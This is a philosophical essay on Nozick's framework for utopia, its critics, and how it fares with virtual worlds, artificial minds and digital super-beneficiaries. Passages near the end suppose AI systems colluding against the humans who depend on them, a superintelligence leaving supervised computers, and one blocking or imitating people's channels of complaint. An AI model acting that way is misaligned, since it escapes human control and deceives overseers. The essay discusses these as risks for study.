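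Nozick illustrates the opposite problem with a community of *n* people that produces *n*² units of benefit and shares them equally. Ten people get 10 each and eleven get 11 each, so everyone always prefers a larger community and none is ever stable. The community of ten also couldn't give all its members what they contribute. With one member fewer, it would produce 81 units, so each member contributes 19. Giving all ten that much would take 190 units, but the community produces only 100. Nozick acknowledges that his argument is intuitive and that he hasn't shown that stable associations exist. His result about contributions is best read as a claim about any stable associations that do exist, and its upper limit is much better supported than the exact figure.

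The result is also less harsh than it sounds, because what Mira takes is only what the others give up for her, which may be worth far less than what she receives. She may greatly value her neighbours' conversation, for example, even if they give up nothing to provide it. Nozick uses this to argue that nobody would choose to be the one star among dull admirers, and that stable associations would bring together people with different talents who enjoy one another's company. These claims are an attractive guess about human tastes, but they don't follow from the model.

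He also allows exceptions. Members may give away part of their share, and if everyone in a world accepts another principle, such as equal division, that principle determines what they receive. The agreement must be unanimous because dissenters will leave for a world of people who think as they do. Nozick adds that the principle might be "quite atrocious", so a stable world need not be good by any external standard.

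### From worlds to communities

Actual people can't create worlds, but they can form communities. Nozick thinks the model's nearest real counterpart is a society with many kinds of community, which people can found, leave, and join if the members admit them. He calls this the *framework*, or *meta-utopia*. He doubts that any single society could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha and Frank Sinatra. Even people with the same values may weigh them differently, and since no community can realise every good at once, they will want different compromises.

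The framework differs from the model in four ways. People can't create the companions they want, so a community may never find enough members. Communities can invade or pollute one another, whereas imagined worlds affect each other only by attracting members. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes time and money. And some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Nozick concedes that when we can't meet all the conditions of an ideal, meeting as many as possible may be worse than departing from it further. He argues that the framework is still better than the alternatives, but says his arguments don't establish this.

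The costs of moving affect what stability tells us. Suppose Tom values life in his own village at 60 and life in another at 70, but moving would cost him 15. He stays, even though he knows of a village he would like better. Bader concludes that a stable community counts as utopian only if its members would stay even if leaving were free and nobody coerced them. This makes the test hard to apply, because an observer can count the people who leave but not those who would have left if they could afford to. (The blog post *What is Utopia* (2016) suggests that the theory has implications for online and virtual communities, where moving may be much cheaper.)

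Communities within the framework can be far from libertarian. They may ban books or regulate sex, and a small communist community may refuse to let members stay if they opt out of sharing. Nozick thinks a nation may not do this. The difference, he says, is that people in a face-to-face community can't avoid seeing what offends them, and that they may own their land jointly. But he is uneasy about villages with public streets. He asks whether a majority that can require everyone to wear clothes in the street can also require everyone to wear a badge showing that they have given to the needy. He says he doesn't see his way through such questions and leaves them open.

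Someone has to protect the right to leave, and Nozick gives this job to a central authority. It would also stop communities from seizing one another's people and property, and settle disputes they couldn't resolve peacefully. Nozick raises three problems with the right to leave but doesn't solve them. A community may have paid for a doctor's training on condition that she work there. A father may want to leave his children behind. Children also need to know what other lives are possible, but their parents may have joined the community precisely to keep such knowledge out.

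A person may also join a community that later changes for the worse. Nozick recognises that "leave if you don't like it" is a hard thing to say to someone who has spent decades there. He proposes that members sign a contract on joining that entitles them to compensation if the community departs from an agreed structure. This could help founders who foresee the danger and can bargain for such a contract, but it does little for people born there.

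### Trial instead of design

Nozick also argues that even if one kind of society is best for everyone, somebody has to discover what it is. People could use a *design device*, working out a description of a single society in advance and then copying it, or a *filter device*, starting with many candidates and eliminating the bad ones. Against design, he has us picture cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and asks why our own plans should be any less comical.

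Filtering usually takes less knowledge than design, just as a reader can reject a bad novel without being able to write a good one. In the framework, people try out communities, leave or modify those they dislike, and copy those they admire. As communities improve, people become harder to please and have better ideas for new communities. People can also revive a rejected idea when circumstances change, which biological evolution can't easily do. Anyone may still design a community and try to recruit members.

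This is a good argument for letting people experiment, but the filter removes only communities that people leave. Departures reliably identify bad communities only if members can recognise what is bad for them, know of something better and have the means to leave. A community may survive because it hides the alternatives from its members. Failed trials also harm people, including children who grow up in a bad community and can't relive those years elsewhere. Nozick admits that other filters are possible, so the general advantages of filtering aren't a reason to prefer his framework in particular.

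In a footnote, Nozick points out that "the best possible society" is ambiguous. It could mean the society with the best principles of institutional design, which guard against bad rulers but make some good results harder to achieve, or the society in which everything happens to turn out best. He is interested in the first. He thinks it would be silly to choose institutions by their best possible result, because such optimism carries a high risk of disaster.

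### Inspiration and common ground

Nozick ends by declaring that the framework *is* the minimal state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this state to a business, with clients and directors instead of citizens and a legislature, and fees instead of taxes. Bader finds three arguments in the chapter for preferring the minimal state to other states, but thinks each falls short. The arguments are that it is inspiring, that it is common ground for all utopians, and that it is the best means of reaching utopia.

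Bader accepts that people may be inspired by their own ideal community, but it is less clear why the arrangement that contains it should inspire them. It will inspire people who value variety or free choice, but not those who think that most of the other communities are wicked, and Nozick had promised not to rely on any particular view of the good. Utopian experiments are also possible in many states that are more than minimal. A country with public hospitals, for example, can still have monasteries and communes. Bader concludes that Nozick can use the argument to answer the complaint that a minimal state is dull, but not to show that such a state is better than its rivals.

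The argument from common ground begins with Nozick's division of utopians into three kinds. *Existential* utopians (Bader calls them existentialists) want their kind of community to exist for those who choose it. *Missionary* utopians want everyone to live that way but will use only persuasion. *Imperialist* utopians are willing to use force. An existential vegetarian would be content with a vegetarian village, a missionary one would send speakers to other villages, and an imperialist one would close the butchers' shops there by force. The first two kinds can support the framework, and Nozick expects even most imperialists to accept it eventually, once everyone is good enough to choose the right pattern freely.

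Bader argues, more precisely, that the minimal state is the most extensive state under which everyone can belong to the community they think best, no matter what people want. A state that required every community to run a school would prevent anyone whose ideal community had no school from living in it. If nobody wanted a community without a school, the rule would make no difference. So once everyone was in their ideal community, even a large state would in effect do only what a minimal state does.

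Critics object that Nozick's framework leaves out imperialists. Fowler, in *Stability and Utopia; A Critique of Nozick’s Framework Argument*, says that nothing in Nozick's theory is both new and good. By Bader's account, Fowler thinks that the framework forbids imperialist communities, and that they would see the minimal state as forcing its own ideals on them. Bader answers that the framework forbids only their attacks on others. The vegetarian raiders can run their own village exactly as they like, as long as they stay out of everyone else's. But Bader concedes that no framework can satisfy people who want a different one.

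In his *Reason* review, *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Mack reads Nozick as showing that rational utopians would choose the minimal state. According to Bader, Mack and others object that Nozick has to rely on unstated moral assumptions to rule out conquest. Bader replies that Nozick doesn't need them, because utopia has to be best for each person and so can satisfy only preferences that everyone could satisfy together. People's preferences about their own community meet this condition in principle, but preferences about how others live don't.

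This shows that Nozick doesn't need a full theory of rights to exclude the raiders. But an imperialist could ask why utopia must be best for *each* person, by that person's own standard. The requirement gives everyone's judgement equal standing, which is a moral assumption, though a modest one. Preferences about one's own community may also be compatible only in principle. If fifty people want a village that needs a doctor, and the only doctor wants to live somewhere else, nobody can satisfy them all with the actual population.

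### Killing the dissatisfied, or changing their minds

Even if the common-ground argument works, it shows only that a state should do no more than the minimal state does, not that it should do that much or that there should be a state at all. Bader also notes that the framework is supposed to protect people's assets, though the argument doesn't determine who owns what.

His most serious finding is that a community can pass the stability test no matter how it became stable. Suppose ten of a community's hundred members would rather live elsewhere. The rulers could let the ten go, kill them, or brainwash them until they loved the place. In each case, every remaining member thinks there is nowhere better, so the community passes, because the test covers only the people who exist now and the preferences they have now.

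People could even be forced into utopia. If guards drag a man into a community and he then judges it the best there is, it is utopian for him. Locking the gates also does no harm by this standard until somebody wants to leave.

Nozick would condemn the killing and the brainwashing by appealing to rights, but he wanted this argument to stand without them. This is especially awkward for him because his stability test ignores history, the same fault he found in judging justice by a table of present incomes. His ban on stipulated wants doesn't help, since it restricts what people may imagine when they create a world, and the rulers are dealing with people who already exist. In an early footnote, Nozick says that a "short nice history" should lead from people like us to the inhabitants of utopia, and that people are not to be transformed. That condition would exclude the brainwashers, but he never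 adds it to the definition of stability.

*What is Utopia* considers adding a requirement that people's judgements be authentic. In its example, a failed dancer berates her child for years until the child wants to become a dancer too. It seems wrong to say that the best possible world for the child is one that satisfies this wish. But there is no agreed test of authenticity, and all our preferences have causes, many of them in our upbringing. Whoever decided which preferences were authentic would be overruling some people's judgements about their own lives, which the internal standard was supposed to prevent.

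Promises cause a different conflict. Nozick thinks a free system would let people bind themselves by contract, and even sell themselves into slavery. Suppose a woman signs up to a commune for ten years and comes to hate it after two. Under his theory of rights, the commune may hold her to the contract. But Bader points out that under the stability test she must be able to leave, because she doesn't think the commune is the best community for her. The book's theory of rights therefore conflicts with its model of utopia, which depends on the right to leave.

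### Is the minimal state the best means?

The remaining argument is that the minimal state brings people closer to utopia than other states do. Bader replies that this depends on the circumstances. Tom stays in his second-best village because he can't afford to move, and a state that taxed people to pay moving costs might help him. Others may stay because they can't coordinate a move with their friends, wrongly believe that a better community would collapse, or are weak-willed. A larger state would sometimes handle these problems better than a smaller one and sometimes worse, and only evidence about actual societies could show how often.

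The argument also needs a way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. This isn't necessary in a perfect utopia, where everyone is satisfied, but it is when people can only get closer to one. Bader describes an association that would fail without one person who prefers to live elsewhere. If that person is the doctor, forcing her to stay would leave fifty people satisfied and one dissatisfied, while letting her go would leave one satisfied and fifty dissatisfied. If the aim is to satisfy as many people as possible, she has to stay. Nozick's rights are *side constraints*, limits on what may be done to someone regardless of the good that would result, and an argument about the best means can't establish limits of that kind.

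Some critics reject the internal standard and say that a society can be bad even if its members prefer it to every other. Bader answers that an external standard makes "utopia" a label for whatever a theory of value already recommends, whereas the internal standard yields new and interesting results. That is a reason to study Nozick's definition, but not to think that it identifies the best societies. Bader also suggests that people should at least recognise the best society as the best, and that anyone who believes in an external standard should be humble enough about it to let others experiment. Someone who believes in an external standard could accept both suggestions and still want the state to pay for experiments when people are too cautious to try any.

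### When the rich leave

The philosopher Peter Singer raised a more practical objection in *The right to be rich or poor* (The New York Review of Books, 1975). His central question, quoted in Wolff's *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, was whether a community that wanted a lot of redistribution could survive if its rich members left and destitute people from harsher communities applied to join.

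Suppose ten households in a village share their income equally. Two earn 30 each and eight earn 5 each, so the total is 100 and every household gets 10. The two high earners can triple their income by leaving. If they do, the other eight have 5 each. If those eight then admit eight households that earn 2 each, every household gets 3.5. The villagers could turn the newcomers away or stop the rich from taking their property with them, but Wolff thinks that such measures might destroy the spirit that brought people to the village.

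Nozick's own argument about contributions implies that the rich will leave communities that share equally. In his model, equal sharing lasts because people can imagine a world full of others who believe in it, and anyone who stops believing leaves. But actual founders have to recruit existing people, and those who gain most from equal sharing often have the least to contribute.

Bader replies to a different complaint of Singer's, that the framework takes too little account of the historical circumstances in which people choose. According to Bader, this complaint presupposes an external standard for judging preferences, which the framework doesn't use. That reply doesn't resolve the village case, because the eight remaining households are worse off by their own standard. They wanted to live in a community that shared 100 units, and it no longer exists.

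Wolff expects the same pressures to work throughout the framework. Communities need land, and outsiders will offer their members money for it. A farming community that sells its land may not be able to afford to buy back in. He thinks communities that do well in the market will grow while the rest shrink, even if nobody wants them all to be alike, until the framework resembles nineteenth-century capitalism, with the poor dependent on charity. Wolff bases this forecast on reasoning about incentives rather than a study of actual communities. He allows that some unusual communities will survive, as the kibbutzim that Nozick mentions have done. Nozick offers no rival forecast, since he refuses to guess what the framework would look like after 150 years. He could reply that those who sold their land chose freely, but their neighbours who didn't sell may also lose the community they wanted.

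## Freely chosen communities in a world with advanced AI

Much of the trouble with Nozick's framework comes from the need for land and the difficulty of moving. A community inside a computer needs almost no land, and its members could leave in seconds. *Automation and Utopia* (Danaher 2019) recommends that people retreat to "virtual" worlds once machines do most of the work.

John Danaher, a legal scholar at Galway in Ireland, reaches this recommendation partly by ruling out alternatives. He thinks paid work is bad for most people most of the time and that we should hasten its end. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher 2019) describes employment as a collective action problem. Each person often has good reason to take a job, but when everyone does, work becomes insecure and unequal, and leaves workers under the arbitrary power of their employers. However, machines able to end paid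 work would probably also outdo us at scientific discovery and at relieving suffering, which people might have hoped to do with their free time. We could try to keep up by merging with machines, but Danaher doubts that this "cyborg utopia" is the answer, because the technology may come too late and, if it worked, might draw people back into the jobs they had escaped. He prefers a virtual utopia.

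In FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, Danaher uses "virtual" to cover simulations and also games of all kinds, whose players know that the rules are arbitrary. Golfers could walk up to the hole and drop the ball in, but they agree to hit it with a club instead. Danaher takes this idea from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defines a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Half of Danaher's proposal is a life centred on games, with plenty of time for friends and family. The other half is Nozick's meta-utopia, for which Danaher relies on computers.

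### Cheap worlds

In *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life*, Danaher looks for a better version of the meta-utopia than the minimal state. Physical space runs out, and somebody has to police the borders between communities, some of which may want to convert or conquer the rest. Danaher suggests that simulated worlds could multiply almost without limit and would be easier to keep apart. A community on one server couldn't physically invade a community on another, though it could still hire a hacker to attack it.

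Easy moves would also make Nozick's stability test more informative. Tom stayed in his second-best village because moving was hard. If moving between virtual villages took almost no effort, he would leave. People who stayed in a virtual village would therefore be more likely to be there because they thought it the best available. Founding a community would also be cheaper, since a failed experiment would waste some computing time rather than a farm.

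Tom may still lose his friends, his reputation and the things he has made when he leaves, and a host that wants to keep him could refuse to let him export them. Companions would be easier to find, because people can share simulated worlds with artificial characters as well as with one another. Fifty people who need a doctor could have a programmed one. But whoever programs the doctor may also decide what the doctor wants, a power that Nozick deliberately denied to the people who imagine worlds in his thought experiment.

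### Who runs the servers

Pitts, reviewing *Automation and Utopia*, objects that Danaher doesn't thoroughly discuss how to protect users from exploitation by whoever owns or operates the simulations. This is a serious gap, because a member who leaves a world may still be under the same host. If one company hosts a thousand worlds, members who dislike one world's rules can move to another, so the founders have to compete for members. But the company sets the fees and can read the messages in every world. Members can put pressure on the company by threatening to leave only if another host will take them.

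Danaher comes closest to an answer in his replies to other worries. Some critics fear that people would use virtual worlds to indulge in cruelty, and he points out that platforms can trace and ban users. They can, but an owner could abuse the same powers. Other critics fear that the technology makes people passive, and he replies that good design and regulation could solve at least part of the problem. He also says that the meta-utopia might need a "larger and more powerful government than any we have ever created".

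Such a government could force hosts to let members leave with their data. It would probably also have to support the members, since Danaher assumes that everyone will share fairly in what the machines produce, through a basic income or something similar. Households that live on a public income lose less when a rich neighbour leaves, so this would ease the problem of Singer's village, where the high earners left and the rest became poorer. But the various communities in Danaher's proposal would then exist under a taxing state that Nozick would have rejected. People also couldn't leave that state as easily as a simulated world because, as Danaher stresses, their bodies remain in the physical one.

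### Whether the life is worth wanting

Danaher defends a life of games mainly because it lets people practise a craft. A chess master or a furniture maker finds fulfilment in skilled performance, and the need to earn money distorts that performance. Nobody now needs a blacksmith to make a sword by hand, so someone who does it for love is already close to playing a game. Danaher denies that a life of games would be lonely, since jobs also keep people from their friends and families. He also denies that it would be selfish, because refusing to work is selfish mainly when other people have to work to support you.

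Danaher gives more attention to the objection that a life in which machines cure diseases while people play would be impoverished. He replies that different lives contain different mixtures of goods, which we can't easily rank. He adds that we may even have a duty to let machines take over. If self-driving cars prove safer, people who insist on driving put others at risk, and he thinks the same reasoning could apply in many other fields. This is a good reason to let machines practise medicine if they do it better, but it doesn't show that the doctor who steps aside will have a good life, because doing our duty can leave us worse off.

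Danaher also defines games as trivial, meaning that winning serves no higher purpose, yet he holds that people in virtual worlds can do one another real good, for instance by giving away virtual resources. He concedes that many harms there are minor, because a victim can restore a "killed" character from a backup and replace stolen property at once. This closely resembles Hume's society of abundance, and it makes gifts minor too, since the recipient could have had the same thing for free. Abundance doesn't make friendship, teaching or humiliation minor, and Danaher is right that these are real even when they happen through a screen. The appeal of the life he describes rests mostly on friendship, teaching and the skills people develop.

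### Lasting cultures and open borders

Danaher mainly asks how people would live in these worlds. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, asks whether a system of many communities could last after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The paper uses two variables. *Cultural integrity* is how well a community preserves its way of life, by assimilating newcomers and passing its values on to children. *Membrane permeability* is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Setting each variable high or low gives four trajectories.

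| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures reproduce themselves** | Meta-dystopian enclosure: many sealed communities, each fixed in its own values | Meta-utopian uplift: distinct communities that people can join and leave |
| **Cultures fail to reproduce themselves** | Cultural collapse: communities lose their identities and nobody can start new ones | Monocultural takeover: one culture spreads everywhere |

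Takeover could happen without anyone intending it, if the ideas that spread most easily displace all the others. It could also begin with force, if a state with a decisive lead in AI imposes its language and values on people whose grandchildren come to prefer them. Or everyone might willingly adopt a single vision of the good society. Enclosure usually starts as a defence against takeover. Mountains once protected Tibetan Buddhism, and a future community could protect itself by using AI to screen every incoming message. The same community might also stop admitting people for fear of foreign influence.

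The remedy for each danger makes the other worse. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote the subsection of Ramsahoye's paper on this "symmetry problem", observes that a community which closes its borders to protect its culture also traps its members, suppresses dissent and stops learning from outsiders. If it opens its borders, its culture is under threat again. A selective defence, perhaps a filter that stops manipulation but lets argument through, would solve the problem, but Aggarwal calls it an open empirical question whether such a defence is possible.

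Even if it can, somebody has to decide what to filter. Nozick allows missionaries to persuade but forbids imperialists to use force. Ramsahoye describes propaganda that AI fits to each listener's psychological weaknesses, which neither uses force nor offers reasons. An authority that wanted to block this propaganda but let missionaries speak would need to know which changes of mind were authentic. *What is Utopia*, one of Danaher's own blog posts, found no agreed test for that.

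The matrix also relies on a different standard from Nozick's. Bader explains that in Nozick's model a variety of communities matters only because people's preferences vary. If everyone freely came to want the same kind of community, a single culture would be utopia. Ramsahoye counts even this outcome as a failure, because the future would then lack values that nobody yet holds. Ramsahoye also considers it a lesser moral catastrophe if variety lasts forever and worse communities never give way to better ones. Neither judgement depends on what the members themselves prefer. This may be a sensible safeguard against everyone being wrong, but it means that members' contentment doesn't settle which future is best.

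The two variables are weaker predictors than they appear in the table. A sect that terrifies its children into obedience has high cultural integrity, and people with weak traditions and open borders might create a varied city instead of a uniform world.

### When a maker sets the members' wishes

Ramsahoye lists manufacturing members whose values leave them with no wish to go as one possible tool of enclosure. Nozick barred people who imagine a world from stipulating that its inhabitants want to stay, but nothing in his model stops an actual developer of artificial minds from building that wish into them. Neither Nozick nor Ramsahoye works out what the model implies for these minds or for the humans who live beside them, so the following arguments are extrapolations from Nozick's premises.

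Suppose a firm founds a community called Harbour and fills it with a thousand artificial minds, all of them free to leave, and none does. How strongly this suggests that Harbour treats them well depends on whether the firm chose their tastes. Say that a member whose tastes the firm didn't choose would stay with a probability of 90% if Harbour treated its members well and 30% if it treated them badly. An outsider who thought good and bad treatment equally likely, and then saw this member stay, should raise the probability of good treatment from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. But if the firm trained its minds to prefer Harbour whatever happens, they would stay in either case, and the probability should remain 50% however many of them stayed.

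A defender of the internal standard could reply that staying isn't meant to be evidence of anything else, because Harbour is utopian for its members simply if they rank it first. That is a reason to let them stay, since moving them would frustrate the wishes they now have. It isn't a reason to create these minds in preference to others. The firm could have trained a thousand minds to love a rival community, and each group would then have approved of its own home, much like the households under Ration and Trade. (Whether anyone may create contented servants is a further question.)

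The ban would also have to cover selection, because a developer that trains ten versions of an AI and keeps the one that complains least has chosen contentment without understanding its cause. Otherwise, the developer might say that it doesn't know how training produces contentment, and Nozick permits imaginers to use causes whose effects they don't know. Bader's proposal of random populations helps less here than it does with humans, because somebody must choose the range of preferences to draw from.

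Willing membership would mean more if it depended on how Harbour treated its members. Inspectors could place copies of its artificial minds in a version of Harbour with worse rules, such as one that denies them computing power for their own projects, and see whether they ask to leave. The minds' approval of the original would mean little unless the copies asked to leave. Even then, a firm that expected the inspection could have trained them to ask, and the experiment would be cruel if the minds can suffer. It would be safer for someone with no stake in any community to shape the minds before they joined one. Parents also shape their children's wishes, but less reliably, and other people influence the children too. If developers had no more control than parents do, the consent of artificial minds would be worth about as much as ours.

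### When humans add nothing

Nozick argues that members of a stable association receive what they add to it. If an association of machines produces 10,000 units a year, and still produces 10,000 after ten humans join, each human adds nothing and so cannot bargain for a share. If each human also consumes 5 units of food and housing, the machines lose 50 units by keeping them and would prefer the same world without them.

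In the model this does the humans little harm. They can imagine a world of their own, with fields, and keep whatever they produce there. If the ten of them can produce 100 units, they have 100 to share, just as they would if the machines didn't exist. But they are protected only because they can get a new world by imagining it. On an actual planet, humans and machines need some of the same land and energy. If a field yields 20 units when humans farm it and 200 when machines use it, the machines can easily outbid the farmers, as outsiders with money do in Wolff's forecast.

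Humans who already own the field are much better off because they could charge the machines up to 200 for its use. But they now contribute through their property, and people who own nothing still have nothing to offer. Nozick's utopian argument doesn't specify who owns what, so we can't use it to work out how many people would be in each position.

An economist might argue that humans would always have something to trade, but what they contribute might not be enough to live on. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because she can spend the time on surgery instead. Likewise, leaving some tasks to humans could free machines for more valuable work, so long as machine time is limited. Humans would then contribute something, but a person who adds 1 unit and needs 5 to survive would still depend on other people's property or generosity.

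The machines might also enjoy human company enough to give something up for it, and rival associations would then bid for us as they did for Mira. Or the machines might share what they produce, as Nozick allows. Both possibilities depend on what the machines want, which their makers can influence, so an obvious way to protect humans is to build machines that want to live and share with us. But this comes close to stipulating the machines' wishes, which Nozick barred partly because it would undermine his conclusion about contributions. Humans in this position would need to avoid that conclusion.

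### Enforcing the right to leave

Nozick's central authority has to protect anyone who wants to leave a community. Ramsahoye gives this task to a democratic world federation, which would guarantee exit and entry and also let dissatisfied groups found new communities. The paper's closest existing example is charter cities, new cities with special laws. If a regime traps its members, the federation may need to dismantle it through non-violent, targeted intervention. This assumes that the federation is stronger than the regime.

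An authority may be unable to protect people's freedom to leave a community if a superintelligence there wants them to stay. The authority would first have to learn that someone wanted to leave, through a channel the superintelligence couldn't block or imitate. It would have to judge whether people who said they were happy had reached that view themselves or been talked into it by a superintelligence more persuasive than any human. It would need somewhere to send those who left. It would also need a threat that the superintelligence took seriously, such as cutting off its electricity, but that didn't deprive the human members of heat and food.

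Ramsahoye wants defensive technology to be reliably superior to offensive technology, so that open communities can withstand hostile ones. But the same defences can also stop an authority from freeing people inside a closed community. An authority stronger than every community could both contain the aggressive ones and open the closed ones, but here some communities are stronger than the authority.

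The authority could use powerful AI systems of its own, but it would then have to make sure they obeyed it. It might divide the work among several systems of similar ability, run by different bodies, so that none could safely defy the rest. This would restore something like Hobbes's rough equality among the enforcers. The arrangement would fail if the systems cooperated against the humans who depended on them, and those humans might not notice in time to stop them.

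Machines that counted as members would also have a right to leave. A superintelligence might want to leave a supervised computer and found a community on one of its own, as Nozick's model would allow. An authority that refused to let it go would be running what Nozick called an east-berlin. Ramsahoye would have the system restrain cultures that aim to expand and, if defences fail, exclude or even eliminate them. But if the authority let the superintelligence go and later learned that the new community meant to conquer its neighbours, the authority would probably be too weak to stop it.

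## Nozick's superior beings, utility monsters and minds made to serve

A superintelligence that no authority can restrain might still do wrong by sacrificing people for its own ends. Hume thought we would owe no justice to creatures too weak to fight back. In chapter 3 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considers a different reason for denying someone full protection: that they matter less. He asks why side constraints should protect people when most of us don't think they protect animals.

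### One rule for animals and another for people

Nozick begins by arguing that animals count for something. Suppose you feel like snapping your fingers to music, but you know that through some strange causal connection the snap will kill 10,000 contented cows that nobody owns. He expects you to think you shouldn't do it. Some people explain this by saying that killing animals makes us more likely to kill one another. Nozick finds that puzzling, because if harming animals were all right in itself, people who kept this clearly in mind would have no reason to become more dangerous to humans, just as someone who enjoys hitting baseballs doesn't start hitting heads.

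It is harder to say how much animals count. Suppose you love swinging a baseball bat, and a cow is standing in the only place where you can swing it. You get no pleasure from smashing the cow's skull, but other exercise, such as touching your toes, would be less fun. Nozick asks for a principle that lets us kill animals for the extra pleasure of eating them but doesn't let you swing the bat. He thinks that Americans' extra pleasure from meat doesn't justify eating it. But he admits that the example can't prove this, because a reader who finds no such principle might decide that swinging the bat is all right. Consistency arguments in general have this limit: "they do not say, once a conflict is shown, which view to change".

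Nozick then considers a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It allows sacrificing an animal if the total benefit to people and other animals is greater than the animal's loss, but it forbids sacrificing a person for the benefit of others. The rule about people draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means. Under this position, scientists could cause three monkeys 10 units of suffering each to spare a patient 40 units, but they couldn't do the same to three unwilling people, even to spare a thousand patients.

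Nozick thinks this position gives animals too little. It forbids causing one person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from agony. It also counts only how animals feel, so it seems to let a farmer kill a cow painlessly as long as an equally happy cow takes its place.

### Beings above us

If there is a moral line between animals and people, there could be another one above people. Nozick asks whether beings from another galaxy might have a higher moral status than us, as we are usually thought to have over animals, and whether they could then use us for the greater good. He imagines a scale of organisms with three moral statuses. The table shows whose benefit can justify sacrificing a being of each status.

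| | For higher beings | For equals | For lower beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status 1** | No | No | No |
| **Status 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Status 3** | Yes | Yes | No |

People who accept such a scale would probably give animals status 3 and humans status 1, which leaves status 2 empty. Nozick suggests that humans might have status 2 instead. We have never dealt with anyone higher on the scale, so status 2 would have protected us as well as status 1 in every case we have faced. Our judgements about those cases fit both theories, which disagree only about hypothetical cases such as an alien visit.

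This shows that status 2 is possible, but it isn't evidence that we have it. Someone might prefer status 1 because it gives a simpler rule about people. The hierarchy is simple in a different way, since it applies one principle at every level, while a defender of status 1 has to explain why we may use lower beings but higher beings may not use us.

In Nozick's story, visitors from another planet pass in childhood through every stage of moral development that our psychologists can identify, and then claim to go through fourteen more, which they can't explain to us. They say that as adults they see, as they didn't in childhood, that they may sacrifice us for their well-being, or at least to preserve their higher capacities. We are fallible, and the visitors may understand morality better than we do. But Nozick points out that later stages can be worse than earlier ones, as senility is. The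 visitors also benefit from the conclusion they ask us to take on trust, which is a good reason to demand more evidence than their word.

Our status would also affect what humans may do to one another. If we have status 2, a man might do nothing wrong by handing his neighbour over to the visitors for their benefit, though it would be wrong for him to sacrifice her for his own benefit or another human's.

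A reader who believes that humans may sacrifice animals because humans have greater capacities, but that no superior being may sacrifice humans, has a conflict to resolve. They could accept the visitors' claim, give animals more protection, or argue that what protects people is something a being either has or lacks. Nozick's example doesn't settle which response is right. He looks for a feature that could explain the constraints, and doubts that intelligence alone can, because he sees no reason why being clever should limit what others may do to you. He finds a more promising explanation in people's ability to plan their lives and guide them by an overall conception of how to live. A being that did this better than we do wouldn't obviously gain a right to wreck our plans.

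### Utility monsters

A being could also threaten our share of the world without having a higher status than ours. Nozick's *utility monster* gains far more from any sacrifice than its victims lose, so a theory that maximises total utility seems to require us to sacrifice everything to it.

Suppose ten people have ten loaves each. For each person, the first loaf prevents starvation and is worth 40 units of well-being, while each of the others is worth 1. The total is 490. A monster then arrives that gets 50 units from every loaf, however many it has already eaten. If each person keeps one loaf and the monster takes the other ninety, the total rises to 400 + 4,500 = 4,900. If the monster takes the last ten as well, the people starve but the total rises to 5,000, so a utilitarian has to prefer this outcome.

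The result depends on the monster never getting full and on each loaf doing it more good than survival does a human. If it got only 30 units from each loaf, the total would be highest if every person got one loaf and stayed alive. A utilitarian can reasonably say that it is hard to imagine a creature for which a hundredth loaf matters more than a human life, and that our reaction to such a creature is a poor guide. Derek Parfit also found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life. But he noted that a large enough number of lives has a similar effect, and large numbers are easy to imagine.

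Nozick also applies the example to humans. If people always gain far more from sacrificing animals than the animals lose, then we are utility monsters to them, and his rule for animals would nearly always allow us to sacrifice them.

### Digital minds with stronger claims

A *digital mind* is an artificial system that has, or may have, experiences or interests that count morally. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that some digital minds could actually be utility monsters. They consider that term offensive and instead write of *super-beneficiaries*, which are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and *super-patients*, which have a higher moral status than humans, so their interests count for more even when they are no stronger than ours.

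They describe nine ways in which digital minds could outdo us. The minds could copy themselves quickly, live cheaply and think thousands of times faster than we do, which would matter on almost any theory of well-being. Other advantages depend on the theory. Digital minds might feel pleasure more often or more intensely, have stronger or more easily satisfied wishes, or attain more knowledge, friendship and other goods. Minds much larger or smaller than ours might also produce more well-being from the same resources.

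The argument about resources is the strongest, because it doesn't require unfamiliar kinds of happiness. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy could support either one month of life or 120. The argument about intense pleasure is more speculative. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end all of an animal's chances to reproduce, while no single meal affects those chances as much. People designing digital minds wouldn't have to copy this imbalance.

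The argument about easy wishes seems less threatening to humans. A mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars, in their example, already has what it wants, so it has no reason to compete with us for anything beyond the resources needed to run it. The danger would come from someone who wanted to fill the world with such minds.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that digital minds' claims could outweigh those of humans even if we reject utilitarianism. Suppose a country of a million people spends 12 billion a year to give each of them a basic income of 12,000. If 99 million digital minds join them with an equal claim and the budget stays the same, everyone gets 120. A digital mind might live on that, but a human would starve, even though no one has violated a side constraint or given the digital minds special treatment. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the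 World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates one being outweighing a human with many beings outweighing humans collectively. The basic-income case is of the second kind, because it depends on a very large number of ordinary claimants rather than a utility monster.

That makes population the obvious thing to control. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Most societies would surely limit births, perhaps by making parents set aside enough money in advance to support each child. If we would accept this for humans, we can accept it for digital minds. The comparison works well because it changes how fast people reproduce without changing how much they matter. However, it doesn't cover minds that already exist. Deleting them to make room for newer editions, as companies do with software,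 would raise Nozick's question of whether we may kill someone if we immediately replace them with someone just as happy.

Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. For a utilitarian who wants to maximize total well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They think it might also be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping all the resources, because digital minds could make the world so rich. If total wealth grew a millionfold, for example, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what humans own today.

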